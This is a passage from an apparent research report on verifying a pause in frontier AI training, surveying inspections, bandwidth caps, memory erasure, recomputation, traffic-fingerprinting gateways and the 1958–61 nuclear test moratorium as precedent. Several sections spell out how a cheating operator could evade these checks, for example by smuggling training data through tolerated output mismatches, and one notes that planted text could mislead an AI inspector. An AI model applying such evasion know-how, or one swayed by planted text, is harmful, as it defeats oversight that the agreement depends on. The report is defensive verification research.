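Interviews require access to staff but no new equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question a facility's personnel, and an interviewer who speaks to several people separately may notice contradictions. An official from the employee's own country might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but an employee of a secret state project probably would not speak freely in front of that official. Polygraphs add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Companies could also require five or more employees from different divisions to sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would cost almost nothing, but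 according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, it would probably fail against a highly competent cheat.

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can count chips and install cameras as soon as they have access to a site. Inspectors can also see whether the racks are on and whether fast cables connect them, but they cannot tell by looking whether a running rack is training a model. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database hold an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a few hundred inspectors could cover a large share of it. Most of those sites are American, however, and the United States would first need a comparable list from China.

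The parties could agree to allow short-notice inspections, known as challenge inspections, at suspicious undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever requested one, so nobody knows how a great power would react. Challenge inspections are better at finding undeclared hardware than at establishing what it has computed, because an operator could delete logs or change the running program within minutes but could not remove thousands of chips and their cooling equipment before inspectors arrived a few days later.

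A refusal would also be informative. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation practice, others can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is violating the rules. But a government might refuse entry to a military base for reasons unrelated to AI, so a refusal would be more suspicious at a commercial warehouse.

### Could human auditors be enough?

AI Frontiers proposes what it calls whole-lab inspection, which would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of what their employees and machines do, so granting access might mostly require issuing read-only permissions. Inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most computing power, question staff about them, and have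 AI agents search the records for anything suspicious.

This would let them enforce much finer rules than a limit on operations, including two that power meters could not enforce. They could restrict how long AI agents work unsupervised, or test a model before and after its later stages of training and block its release if its abilities had grown too much.

AI Frontiers compares its plan to the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. Counting warheads is easier because they stay in place, while a finished computation leaves only the records its operator keeps. A company would struggle to maintain false records for long, since many employees would have to cooperate and any of them could talk. A government can avoid the need for false records by moving the project to a site without inspectors.

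When the AI Frontiers article appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, a critic objected that inspectors would not see classified sites and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in an important technology. The critic also doubted that anyone could tell research from inference without going inside a site. A defender of the plan replied that outsiders need to know only where large numbers of chips are. If a government closed such a site to inspectors, the defender argued, others could pressure that government or sabotage the site, as states have done with uranium enrichment plants.

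In the reply, human auditing depends on chip accounting and coercion, and neither would be ready in the first weeks. Estimates of how many chips China has are uncertain by up to a factor of ten, and attacking a site in a nuclear-armed country is much more dangerous than attacking one in a smaller state. Auditors could therefore check a slowdown at laboratories that had agreed to admit them, but the claim that they are enough to check a comprehensive slowdown is too strong.

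### Making training physically slow

Governments could also try to prevent training instead of watching for it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines five measures that leave inference running. Most rely on chips exchanging far more data during training than when serving users.

The simplest measure is to unplug the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and replace them with connections of about 100 megabytes a second. Devices on the cables could lower the limit further, to about 100 kilobytes a second for each rack, which should be enough for text. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. For a rack of 100, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, a training update of 10 gigabytes would take more than a day to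 send, and a run that needed a thousand such updates in sequence would take over three years.

Recomputing outputs narrows the channel further. The operator declares which model it is serving, and devices record what enters and leaves each server. The verifier reruns a random sample of requests on the declared model and checks that the answers match. Small hardware irregularities can change an answer slightly, so the prototypes tolerated mismatches in about 1 per cent of the output. A cheating operator could use that 1 per cent to send out other data.

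Erasing memory would destroy any training progress stored on the servers. To erase it, the operator fills the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for numbers from random locations, and the server can return them in time only if it has stored them. Afterwards the operator reloads the approved model.

The last measure is proof of work or proof of memory. The verifier estimates how much computation or memory the recorded requests needed and compares that with the servers' capacity. A large gap would suggest that the servers were also running undeclared work.

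Reinforcement learning could defeat weak versions of these checks, because much of the work it involves is inference. A cheat could generate answers on its declared servers, using 95 per cent of its computing power, and calculate new weights at a secret site with the other 5 per cent. The declared servers would send out only the most useful 1 per cent of the answers, disguised as ordinary mismatches. The secret site would send back updated weights, and a 3-gigabyte part of the model would arrive in about eight hours. Developers currently update a model every few minutes during such training, but the author thinks it would still work with updates hours apart. The author concludes that training would hardly slow down with the existing prototypes.

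Any one of the following would change that conclusion.

| Measure | Required level | Reason for the level | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Accounts for more than 95% of computation | The remainder adds little to a secret site of similar size | No demonstration at this level when the analysis appeared |
| Memory erasure | Every few minutes | A 3-gigabyte upload takes eight hours | A later test found it much slower |
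| Recomputation | Less than 0.01% of output can carry hidden data | Published training methods already get worse when they keep one answer in 16 | Prototypes reached about 1% |

The author knew of no demonstration that met any of these requirements, and said it was an open question whether quick checks on inference were feasible. In a later edit, the author wrote that the measures could be developed at short notice, and expected prototypes of some within months. Proof of memory and recomputation seemed the most workable to the author, who reported changing their mind after further thought and conversations and cited no new test.

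Engineers at amodo have since tested memory erasure on Nvidia H200 hardware. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the experiments and estimates that erasing a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Disks are much slower to erase. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes because its write speed fell far below the advertised rate after the first few gigabytes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than 24 hours.

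Erasure every few minutes is therefore not yet feasible, but less frequent erasure might help. If an operator kept its disks outside the server trays and erased the memory after every four hours of service, the servers would be unavailable about 15 per cent of the time. A cheat could upload at most 1.4 gigabytes between erasures, less than half of the 3-gigabyte part, so would have to divide the model into smaller pieces. The system also needs some memory to run the procedure, so up to a gigabyte might survive each erasure, which is about the size of the small hidden model that the original analysis was meant to rule out.

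Even a measure that met its requirement would not work forever. The author expects developers to need at least a year to find training methods that get around it, unless AI systems speed up the search. Installing the stricter measures might also take a year. In the first weeks, only the cables and perhaps the bandwidth limits would be available, and these do not stop the attack through reinforcement learning.

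### Recording now and checking later

Monitors could start collecting evidence before they have good ways to analyse it. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes devices that record traffic on a data centre's network. The operator keeps the full record and gives the verifier only a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The verifier later chooses random entries, and the operator enters them into an isolated computer that releases only the result both sides have agreed to disclose.

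This arrangement suits a pause that starts in a hurry, because anyone who cheats in the first month risks being caught by analysis that monitors might have a year later. But the verifier has to install the recorders inside the data centre, inspect their wiring and use cameras, sensors or guards to make sure that nobody tampers with them. Cankaya wants equipment that governments could deploy in weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are goals for a draft design that has not yet reached laboratory testing.

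Cankaya also argues that the checks need not be perfect, because a party that wants to stay in an agreement cannot afford to be caught. Such a party will not cheat if

q × L > G

where q is the chance of detection, L the loss from being caught and G the gain from cheating. If being caught costs twice what cheating gains, any chance of detection above 50 per cent is enough. The inequality is less reassuring for a short deal. A government that expects the halt to collapse anyway has little to lose, and one that believes a secret lead would be decisive has a great deal to gain.

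Deterrence is also weaker if a cheat can blame every discrepancy on a fault. A failed check might come from hidden training, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. Cankaya therefore wants agreed steps for investigating failed checks and tests that establish how often innocent errors occur, but a hurried pause would start without those tests.

### Stopping everything

A total halt is easier to check than a partial one. Suppose, for example, that a site can draw 100 MW of power. After a total halt, it needs only a little electricity for lighting, security and maintenance, so a reading of 10 MW would need an explanation. If the site is still allowed to serve customers, it might normally draw between 60 and 80 MW, and the daily variation would hide 10 MW of secret training.

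Monitors could look for the rhythm of training instead of total power use, but a small run would be harder to detect. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the training run replaced inference as the main job and accounted for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power. A cheat who trained on a tenth of the site and served customers on the rest would produce a much weaker signal at the meter.

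Sensors on individual chips could find smaller runs, but they need reference recordings that are free of training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of undisguised training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set his alarm threshold, the detector missed one disguised training run completely. Inspectors who had to prepare hundreds of sites within weeks could easily overlook that much training in a recording.

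A total halt also limits a cheat to the hidden 5 per cent of machines. During a partial halt, the cheat can also use the declared 95 per cent to generate answers for reinforcement learning while appearing to serve customers.

Few governments would accept the loss of ordinary AI services for long, and governments would demand exemptions for military and intelligence work, which would recreate the problem of closed sites. A shutdown would also barely affect small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No known method could reliably find all clusters that small. However, many ideas from small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need more chips to find out which ones work.

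A brief total halt could, however, help the parties prepare for a partial one. While the machines were off, technicians could count chips, remove the fast cables and install recorders. The parties could then restart one site at a time, beginning with those that served the most important users. Each site would stay off until its checks were in place, giving its owner a strong reason to help the inspectors.

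### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Every check that requires access also reveals information unrelated to the agreement. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks considers this problem in a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To confirm that a run stayed below its limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data would show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

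In earlier arms control, missile silos were easier to check than fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so outsiders can check it without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector trying to find out which it makes may see valuable commercial processes. A training cluster is as easy to spot as a silo, but like a fermenter it has many uses.

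Better analysis does not remove the trade-off. Software that can detect forbidden training in power or traffic data can also use that data to infer a laboratory's research schedule, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. The other side can also store the data and examine it years later with better AI. Governments that understand this will release less data, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents can then use that uncertainty to demand more access.

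The article proposes a design rule called filterability, under which monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's isolated computer is an attempt to do this. According to the article, it is unproven that any system could do so for frontier computing against a hostile state.

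AI Frontiers is less worried about secrecy because it thinks the secrets are already badly protected. Employees change jobs and discuss discoveries on company messaging systems, and foreign services can bribe staff or break into networks, so it expects that admitting inspectors would change little. That may be true of many algorithms, but it is less plausible for classified clusters. The most open form of inspection could also undermine a pause, because a country with a hidden project could use what its inspectors learned abroad to improve that project.

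Protecting secrets is another reason to start with a total halt. Inspectors at an idle site can see its hardware and cabling, but not its code, customers or experiments. Checking for fast cables also reveals little, since inspectors learn only whether the cables are there. Inspecting a whole lab exposes almost everything, and a government cannot undo that exposure if the deal ends after three months.

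### Starting crudely or waiting

The alternative is to keep training until better tools are ready. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort that included building and installing special equipment. The stricter limits on inference might take about a year. Baker and colleagues expect devices on or near the chips to remain open to evasion until much more research is done, whereas whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need relatively little preparation.

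Relying on crude checks carries two risks that waiting would avoid. Inspectors may miss a covert run and give the honest side false confidence, or they may make a false accusation that ends cooperation. Both risks grow with the length of the pause and the number of activities it permits. During a pause of a few months, a cheat can use only its hidden chips, whereas every competitor can legally train with all of its chips while governments wait for better tools. A short, nearly total pause with crude inspection therefore looks better than waiting, provided that governments already think continued training is dangerous enough to justify a pause. The existing checks are too weak for a long pause that leaves customer services running, and starting one early would mostly give cheats more time.

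Without on-site access, a government could confirm that the largest known data centres had shut down, because their heat and power use would fall sharply. It could also run intelligence operations, follow purchases, offer rewards and asylum to informants, and question people who had left the other country. Inspectors would need access to the sites to count chips, check cables, install recorders, carry out challenge inspections, or confirm that a running data centre was only serving its customers. If Beijing and Washington refused to admit each other's inspectors, the only halt they could check with much confidence would be a shutdown of the big data centres.

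## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 and its detection research

The nuclear test moratorium that began in late 1958 is the closest precedent for halting first and improving detection afterwards. For almost three years, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons. They had no treaty, no inspectors on each other's territory and no reliable way to tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

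The United States and the Soviet Union had already argued about whether a test halt or controls should come first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the Soviet Union originally wanted to stop testing and set up controls later, arguing that inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The United States wanted controls first, arguing that a closed society could test in secret and take the lead. In 1957 Moscow moved towards the American position, offering a halt of two or three years with control posts on its territory.

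### The experts' network

Underground testing made detection difficult. Tests in the air or the sea send out sound, radio waves or radioactive debris, but a deep enough underground test can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves. The first fully contained underground test, Rainier, took place in Nevada in September 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

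Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that a single Western team faced four delegations from the East. The Soviet government regarded the meeting as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans thought it would establish whether a treaty was feasible.

The only accepted way to recognise an explosion was by its "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should move up first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should move down first. The method works only if the first movement stands out from the background noise at several stations.

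The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The experts' report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The West wanted to inspect every such event, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection. Rainier was the only underground nuclear explosion that provided data for all these calculations.

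The day after the conference, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, provided that the Soviet Union also stopped. All three countries tested extensively in the meantime.

### Weaker signals and the big hole

Some of those last-minute tests undermined the experts' conclusions. The United States set off eight underground explosions in Nevada that October, and useful seismic data from two of them suggested that an explosion of a given yield produced weaker waves than the experts had assumed. Many more earthquakes would therefore look like an explosion of that yield. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the planned network would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five. That March, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told the British prime minister,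 Harold Macmillan, that about 1,500 earthquakes a year might need checking, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then described a way to muffle an explosion. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock stretches and springs back instead of deforming permanently, which greatly weakens the seismic waves. This is called decoupling. If it makes an explosion look D times smaller, an evader can hide a bomb of up to

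Y_hidden = D × Y_min

where Y_min is the smallest ordinary explosion that the network can identify. With Y_min at five kilotons and D at ten, a cheat could hide 50 kilotons. With Y_min at 20 kilotons and D at 300, Latter's theoretical maximum, the figure would be 6,000. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, warned that most of the weapons development the United States still wanted to do might fit below 50 to 100 kilotons, which meant that the Soviet Union could do the same work in secret.

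Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. They accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could put it into practice. Chemical explosions in cavities later confirmed the effect, though with a factor below 300. Digging the cavity was harder. In 1962 American researchers planned one for an explosion of only 0.1 kilotons and budgeted $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without beginning to build it, even though they had no need to keep it secret.

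Estimates of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions were also far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, the US Air Force's seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur, underestimated how faint a signal the network could detect, and used the wrong conversion from magnitude to yield.

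### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

Killian had asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find ways of restoring the network's lost capability. In March 1959 the panel recommended increasing the number of seismometers at each station from 10 to 100, placing some in deep boreholes, and adding unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones. It thought decoupling would probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield about tenfold, a much smaller reduction than Latter's maximum.

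The panel also wanted much more research, because seismology was a small field whose data were mostly paper records that seldom left the institutions that owned them. The government had been spending about $0.7 million a year on American seismology. The panel proposed about $18 million a year for research and equipment, and another $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Congress provided the research money.

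The Defense Department started the programme, Project Vela, on 2 September 1959, ten months into the moratorium. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists Vela's aims as detecting smaller explosions, distinguishing them from earthquakes and developing techniques for on-site inspection. The project also paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States.

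### A treaty above 4.75 and a halt below it

In January 1960 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, suggested a way to reach an agreement before the research was finished. His letter, enclosed in Calhoun's *Note From Calhoun to Goodpaster*, proposed a permanent ban on the tests that monitors could detect, a temporary halt on smaller ones, and joint research with the Soviet Union. Lloyd pointed out that even the 1958 plan would have meant a virtually uncontrolled halt of two or three years while the parties built the control posts.

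On 11 February the United States proposed a treaty banning all tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Inspectors could visit about 20 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, and joint research would aim to lower the threshold. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the research on condition that nobody tested below the threshold in the meantime.

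The two sides disagreed about how large an explosion the treaty would allow. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of seismic waves, and the formula for converting it to yield varies with the local rock.

| Estimate | Formula (Y in kilotons) | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American view in 1960, from Nevada data | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | About 19 kilotons |
| Soviet view in 1960 | Not given | 1.7 kilotons |
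| Later finding for Nevada | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | About 10 kilotons |
| Later finding for the main Soviet test site | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | About 2.5 kilotons |

The Soviet figure was much too low for Nevada but nearly right for the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing. The treaty would have restricted Soviet tests far more than American officials believed.

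Eisenhower's advisers discussed the Soviet offer on 22 March, in a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. They understood that Moscow wanted a halt of four to five years, with research that used only chemical explosions. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian, thought a vigorous three-year programme would bring major progress but might not solve the whole problem. Romney and a colleague expected the research to take three to five years without a crash programme. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to reject the offer because the Soviet Union might test secretly while the United States complied. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said there was no evidence of Soviet testing.

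Six days later, Eisenhower told Macmillan that he would accept a halt of at most two years, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion*. Macmillan suggested that if research solved the problem, they would sign a full treaty; if it was making good progress, they might extend the halt; and if it showed that inspection was impossible, each side would be free to test again. The two leaders announced on 29 March that they would accept a voluntary halt on small tests once the treaty was signed and the research arranged, but they didn't say publicly how long it would last. The Press's *Bomb Ban Proposal "Very Encouraging"* (1960) reported that the American delegate had privately called four or five years clearly excessive.

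Eisenhower and Macmillan deliberately kept the halt on small tests out of the treaty. Goodpaster recorded in *Supplementary Memorandum of Meeting* that Macmillan argued the West had always refused to sign anything without effective inspection, and that a halt written into the treaty would have to wait for ratification. Eisenhower's lawyers had told him that he could bind the country only until his term ended in January 1961.

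### Explosions for research

Seismologists needed recordings of nuclear explosions to improve their instruments, but the moratorium had stopped the supply of new ones. The Americans therefore wanted to set off about 12 nuclear devices for the research programme. On 3 May the Soviet Union agreed to a strictly limited number of joint explosions, and later that month its scientists described their own research programme, which included chemical explosions.

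The offer soon collapsed. The summit planned for mid-May broke down after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In early June the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced that his country would conduct no underground explosions of any kind. *Atom Ban Talks* (The Press, 1960) reported that he also demanded a detailed examination of every device the Americans exploded.

He had grounds for suspicion, because a research explosion could reveal at least whether a weapon design worked, and the Pentagon planned to combine some of the shots with studies of weapons effects. But American law barred the government from opening its devices to Soviet inspectors unless it declassified them, and declassifying them could have helped other countries build bombs. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that at another meeting, on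 9 June, officials considered using old, simple designs that they could safely declassify, but reached no decision. Vela carried out its chemical explosions but set off no nuclear ones during the halt.

### The end of the halt

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing French tests and the crisis over Berlin, and it did so the next day. Its preparations must have taken some time, whereas the American weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation to test. The largest Soviet bomb that autumn had an estimated yield of 58 megatons. An American panel concluded that the Soviet Union had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

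The Soviet Union resumed testing openly, so better seismographs would not have prevented it. The diplomatic records described here contain no evidence of a secret test. For earlier warning, monitors would have had to look for test preparations, which the halt did not forbid.

The renewed testing gave seismologists the data they had lacked. Six of Vela's new stations and one in Sweden detected the first Soviet underground test in October 1961. In December the United States set off Gnome, a three-kiloton device in New Mexico salt, and recorded stronger waves than a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada had produced. Calculations from the seismic data placed Gnome about 130 km underground, but its actual depth was 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, that depth estimate would have classed the explosion as an earthquake and exempted it from inspection.

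### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over inspections outlasted the moratorium. Khrushchev told Macmillan in early 1959 that the Western plan would let spies use any of 2,000 earthquakes a year as a pretext. Macmillan suggested a fixed annual number of inspections instead. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union first offered three inspections in August 1960, while the United States demanded 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961.

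Vela's results then helped narrow the gap over inspections. By 1962 they had reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The United States reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections, and early in 1963 to seven. The Soviet Union had returned to its offer of two or three. Tsarapkin used the same scientific progress to argue against having any inspectors. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* records him saying that international control might have been necessary five years earlier but no longer was.

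War on the Rocks describes both three and seven inspections a year as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, but the number affected the chance of catching a violation. Suppose that 12 Soviet earthquakes a year remained unidentified and a cheat hid three tests among them. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test, three visits would expose the cheat 52 per cent of the time, and seven would do so 88 per cent of the time. No seismologist could say which percentage was sufficient. A compromise on the number might not have produced a full ban, because many senators would have opposed it.

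In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty did not provide for verification because each side could monitor the three banned environments with its own instruments. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

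### What the research eventually achieved

In the early 1960s, seismologists found a much better way to identify underground explosions. Earthquakes produce strong waves both along the Earth's surface and through its interior, while underground explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. Comparing the two kinds of wave distinguishes explosions from earthquakes without relying on the direction of the first ground motion, which had proved unreliable. In a 1963 comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times stronger than the maximum for explosions whose other waves were similarly strong.

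Vela set off seven underground nuclear explosions of its own between 1963 and 1971. One, in the Aleutian Islands, produced surface waves of magnitude 3.9. An earthquake with equally strong interior waves would be expected to produce surface waves of about magnitude 6.1, roughly 160 times stronger.

The United States spent $202 million (not adjusted for inflation) on seismology under the programme before 1970, much of it on seismometer arrays. By the late 1960s, American monitoring had reached the standard the country's negotiators had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network designed in 1958, which was never built, would have been about ten times better than that standard.

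A full ban still did not follow. In 1973 the chairman of the Senate's arms control subcommittee complained in the Congressional Record that the government's insistence on inspections rested on "extremely weak technical grounds". Treaties of 1974 and 1976 limited underground tests without ending them. President Carter's attempt at a full ban also failed, which the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes to Pentagon doubts and Cold War tensions. Countries signed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force.

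In a 2013 review of the treaty, Corden observes that as instruments improved, officials demanded that they detect ever smaller tests. A government that opposes an agreement can always ask for better detection, so research alone may never settle whether verification is good enough.

### How much the halt contributed

The halt and the accompanying talks gave governments a reason to fund detection research, and one result was the worldwide seismograph network. But it was disappointing data from the October 1958 explosions that led to the Berkner panel. The United States also wanted better seismology to spy on Soviet weapons, so some of the programme might have gone ahead without a halt.

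The most useful results came after August 1961. Gnome showed how much signals varied between regions, foreign tests gave the new stations real explosions to detect, and the surface-wave method needed recordings of both earthquakes and explosions. Richards and Zavales attribute the great improvements in detection to the monitoring of underground tests after 1963. Advisers had expected the research to take three to five years. It produced a promising method about four years after Vela began, but a monitoring system good enough for the proposed treaty took until the late 1960s. Eisenhower's two years and the Soviet Union's four to five would both have been too short to develop such a system.

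The precedent therefore supports starting detection research early more than it supports halting in order to do that research. It is weaker evidence against a halt, because the moratorium ended for political reasons before the research was far advanced, and a jointly agreed series of research explosions might have sped up the work.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Several features of the test ban would probably recur in an AI pause. Detection researchers would again need examples of the banned activity, in this case training runs to calibrate their methods, and rivals might suspect that those runs were also useful for developing AI. Each side could also use the pause to prepare for a quick restart by collecting data, designing models and building data centres. If governments banned only the activity they could detect, developers would have a strong reason to shift to work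 that was still allowed, as weapons laboratories shifted to underground tests after 1963. AI developers might turn to smaller runs or better algorithms.

Latter's cavity was possible in theory, and it greatly damaged confidence in detection before anyone had tried to build one. Proposals to hide training among thousands of small sites likewise rest largely on simulations. Engineers should test them in practice before governments assume that they are easy or impossible.

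Detecting covert training, however, is a very different physical problem. An underground explosion unavoidably sends waves through the Earth, and a seismograph thousands of kilometres away can pick them up even if no one knows where the test took place. Seismologists needed to interpret those waves. A computation need not send out any distinctive signal, so people looking for covert training may have nothing usable, not even the rhythm of its power use, until they get access to the site.

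Geology does not change in response to detection methods, so what seismologists learned about how waves travelled through a region remained useful for decades. By contrast, chips and training methods change every few years, and an operator can change its software in minutes to defeat a published detector.

AI monitors have two advantages that nuclear test monitors lacked. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, whereas an explosion is over almost at once, so instruments and informants have many chances to notice the run. A frontier run also needs thousands of advanced chips, which only a small number of factories make. The countries in the moratorium already had nuclear bombs, so monitors could not rely on denying them the necessary equipment.

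A missed violation may be much more serious for AI than for nuclear testing. A small secret test would have added little to an arsenal that already held thousands of weapons. According to Corden, an American scientific committee concluded in 2012 that the United States could deal with secret testing as effectively under a full ban as without one. War on the Rocks points out that some arms control agreements depend on both sides accepting parity, and that an AI race might not allow this if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. A government that believed this would want a much higher detection rate than the one Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed over.

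## The research programme: tasks, people, money and tests

The main open question in remote detection is which signs of a covert training run, if any, can be observed from outside the data centre. Most of the equipment now under development does not depend on the answer, because it would work inside data centres that their operators have already declared.

### Remote tools

Image analysis is the most advanced remote method. Epoch AI's survey relied on people who knew roughly where to look, so the next step would be software that searches a whole country for cooling equipment and substations and flags any site missing from the declarations. Researchers would need to train it on labelled images of data centres of many designs, and of steelworks, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, which it would have to learn to ignore.

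Work on heat and power needs measurements more than software. One team could take infrared images of fifty data centres with known power use, by day and night and in summer and winter, to find the smallest one it could detect. Another could record the current in power lines at increasing distances from a cooperating data centre until it could no longer distinguish the rhythm of training from noise. Both experiments would be fairly cheap and need little more than the owners' consent.

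Work on trade data still needs a database that tracks how many chips are missing in each country. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US Commerce Department to make sure chipmakers know who their customers are, and to build a chip registry from that information. Intelligence agencies could then search the registry for gaps.

IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and what they use it for, much as the agencies track nuclear material. It proposes bringing analysts of Chinese technology from several agencies into one organisation, giving them access to the same raw intelligence, and hiring AI specialists from the private sector to help them.

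| Tool | What researchers would build | Access needed | Could it find an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | Software trained on data centres and lookalikes | None | Yes, if the site is large |
| Heat and power-line sensing | Measurements at sites with known power use | Owners' consent for calibration | Perhaps |
| Trade-data reconciliation | A database of production, shipments and purchases | None, but registers help | It shows missing chips, not where they are |
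| Power metering | Tamper-resistant meters and classifiers | Installation on site | No |
| Network taps | Devices that record traffic | Installation and physical guarding | No |
| Recomputation | A secure cluster that repeats sampled work | The operator's data and code | No |
| AI inspectors | A model that reads confidential records and gives a short answer | The operator's records | Only if the records mention it |

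The least familiar of these is the AI inspector, a system that both sides would agree on. It would read an operator's confidential files, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. An operator could plant text to mislead it, so IFP would use it only alongside other methods.

### A gateway that fingerprints traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives one of the more detailed designs for on-site equipment. The team, which includes researchers at the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, argues that a covert run is useless if its results cannot leave the building, so a verifier should record everything that crosses the boundary.

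A device called a secure gateway sits between the point where outside encryption ends and the network that leads to the servers. It handles each packet of data as follows.

1. It overwrites parts of the packet's header that the operator could choose freely, since these could carry a hidden message.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
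3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.

The overwriting in step 1 requires random numbers that neither side controls. Each side's device commits to a number, both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can check what the other's equipment sent without having to trust a processor that the other made.

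The verifier later checks a random sample of the records against the work the operator declared. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. They have not built one yet, and their software simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, though other teams have built comparable filters that run at that speed. As with other recomputation methods, the main technical gap is that small mismatches in the recomputed outputs could carry hidden data. Developers such as DeepSeek have published software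 that makes outputs repeatable, which would narrow this gap.

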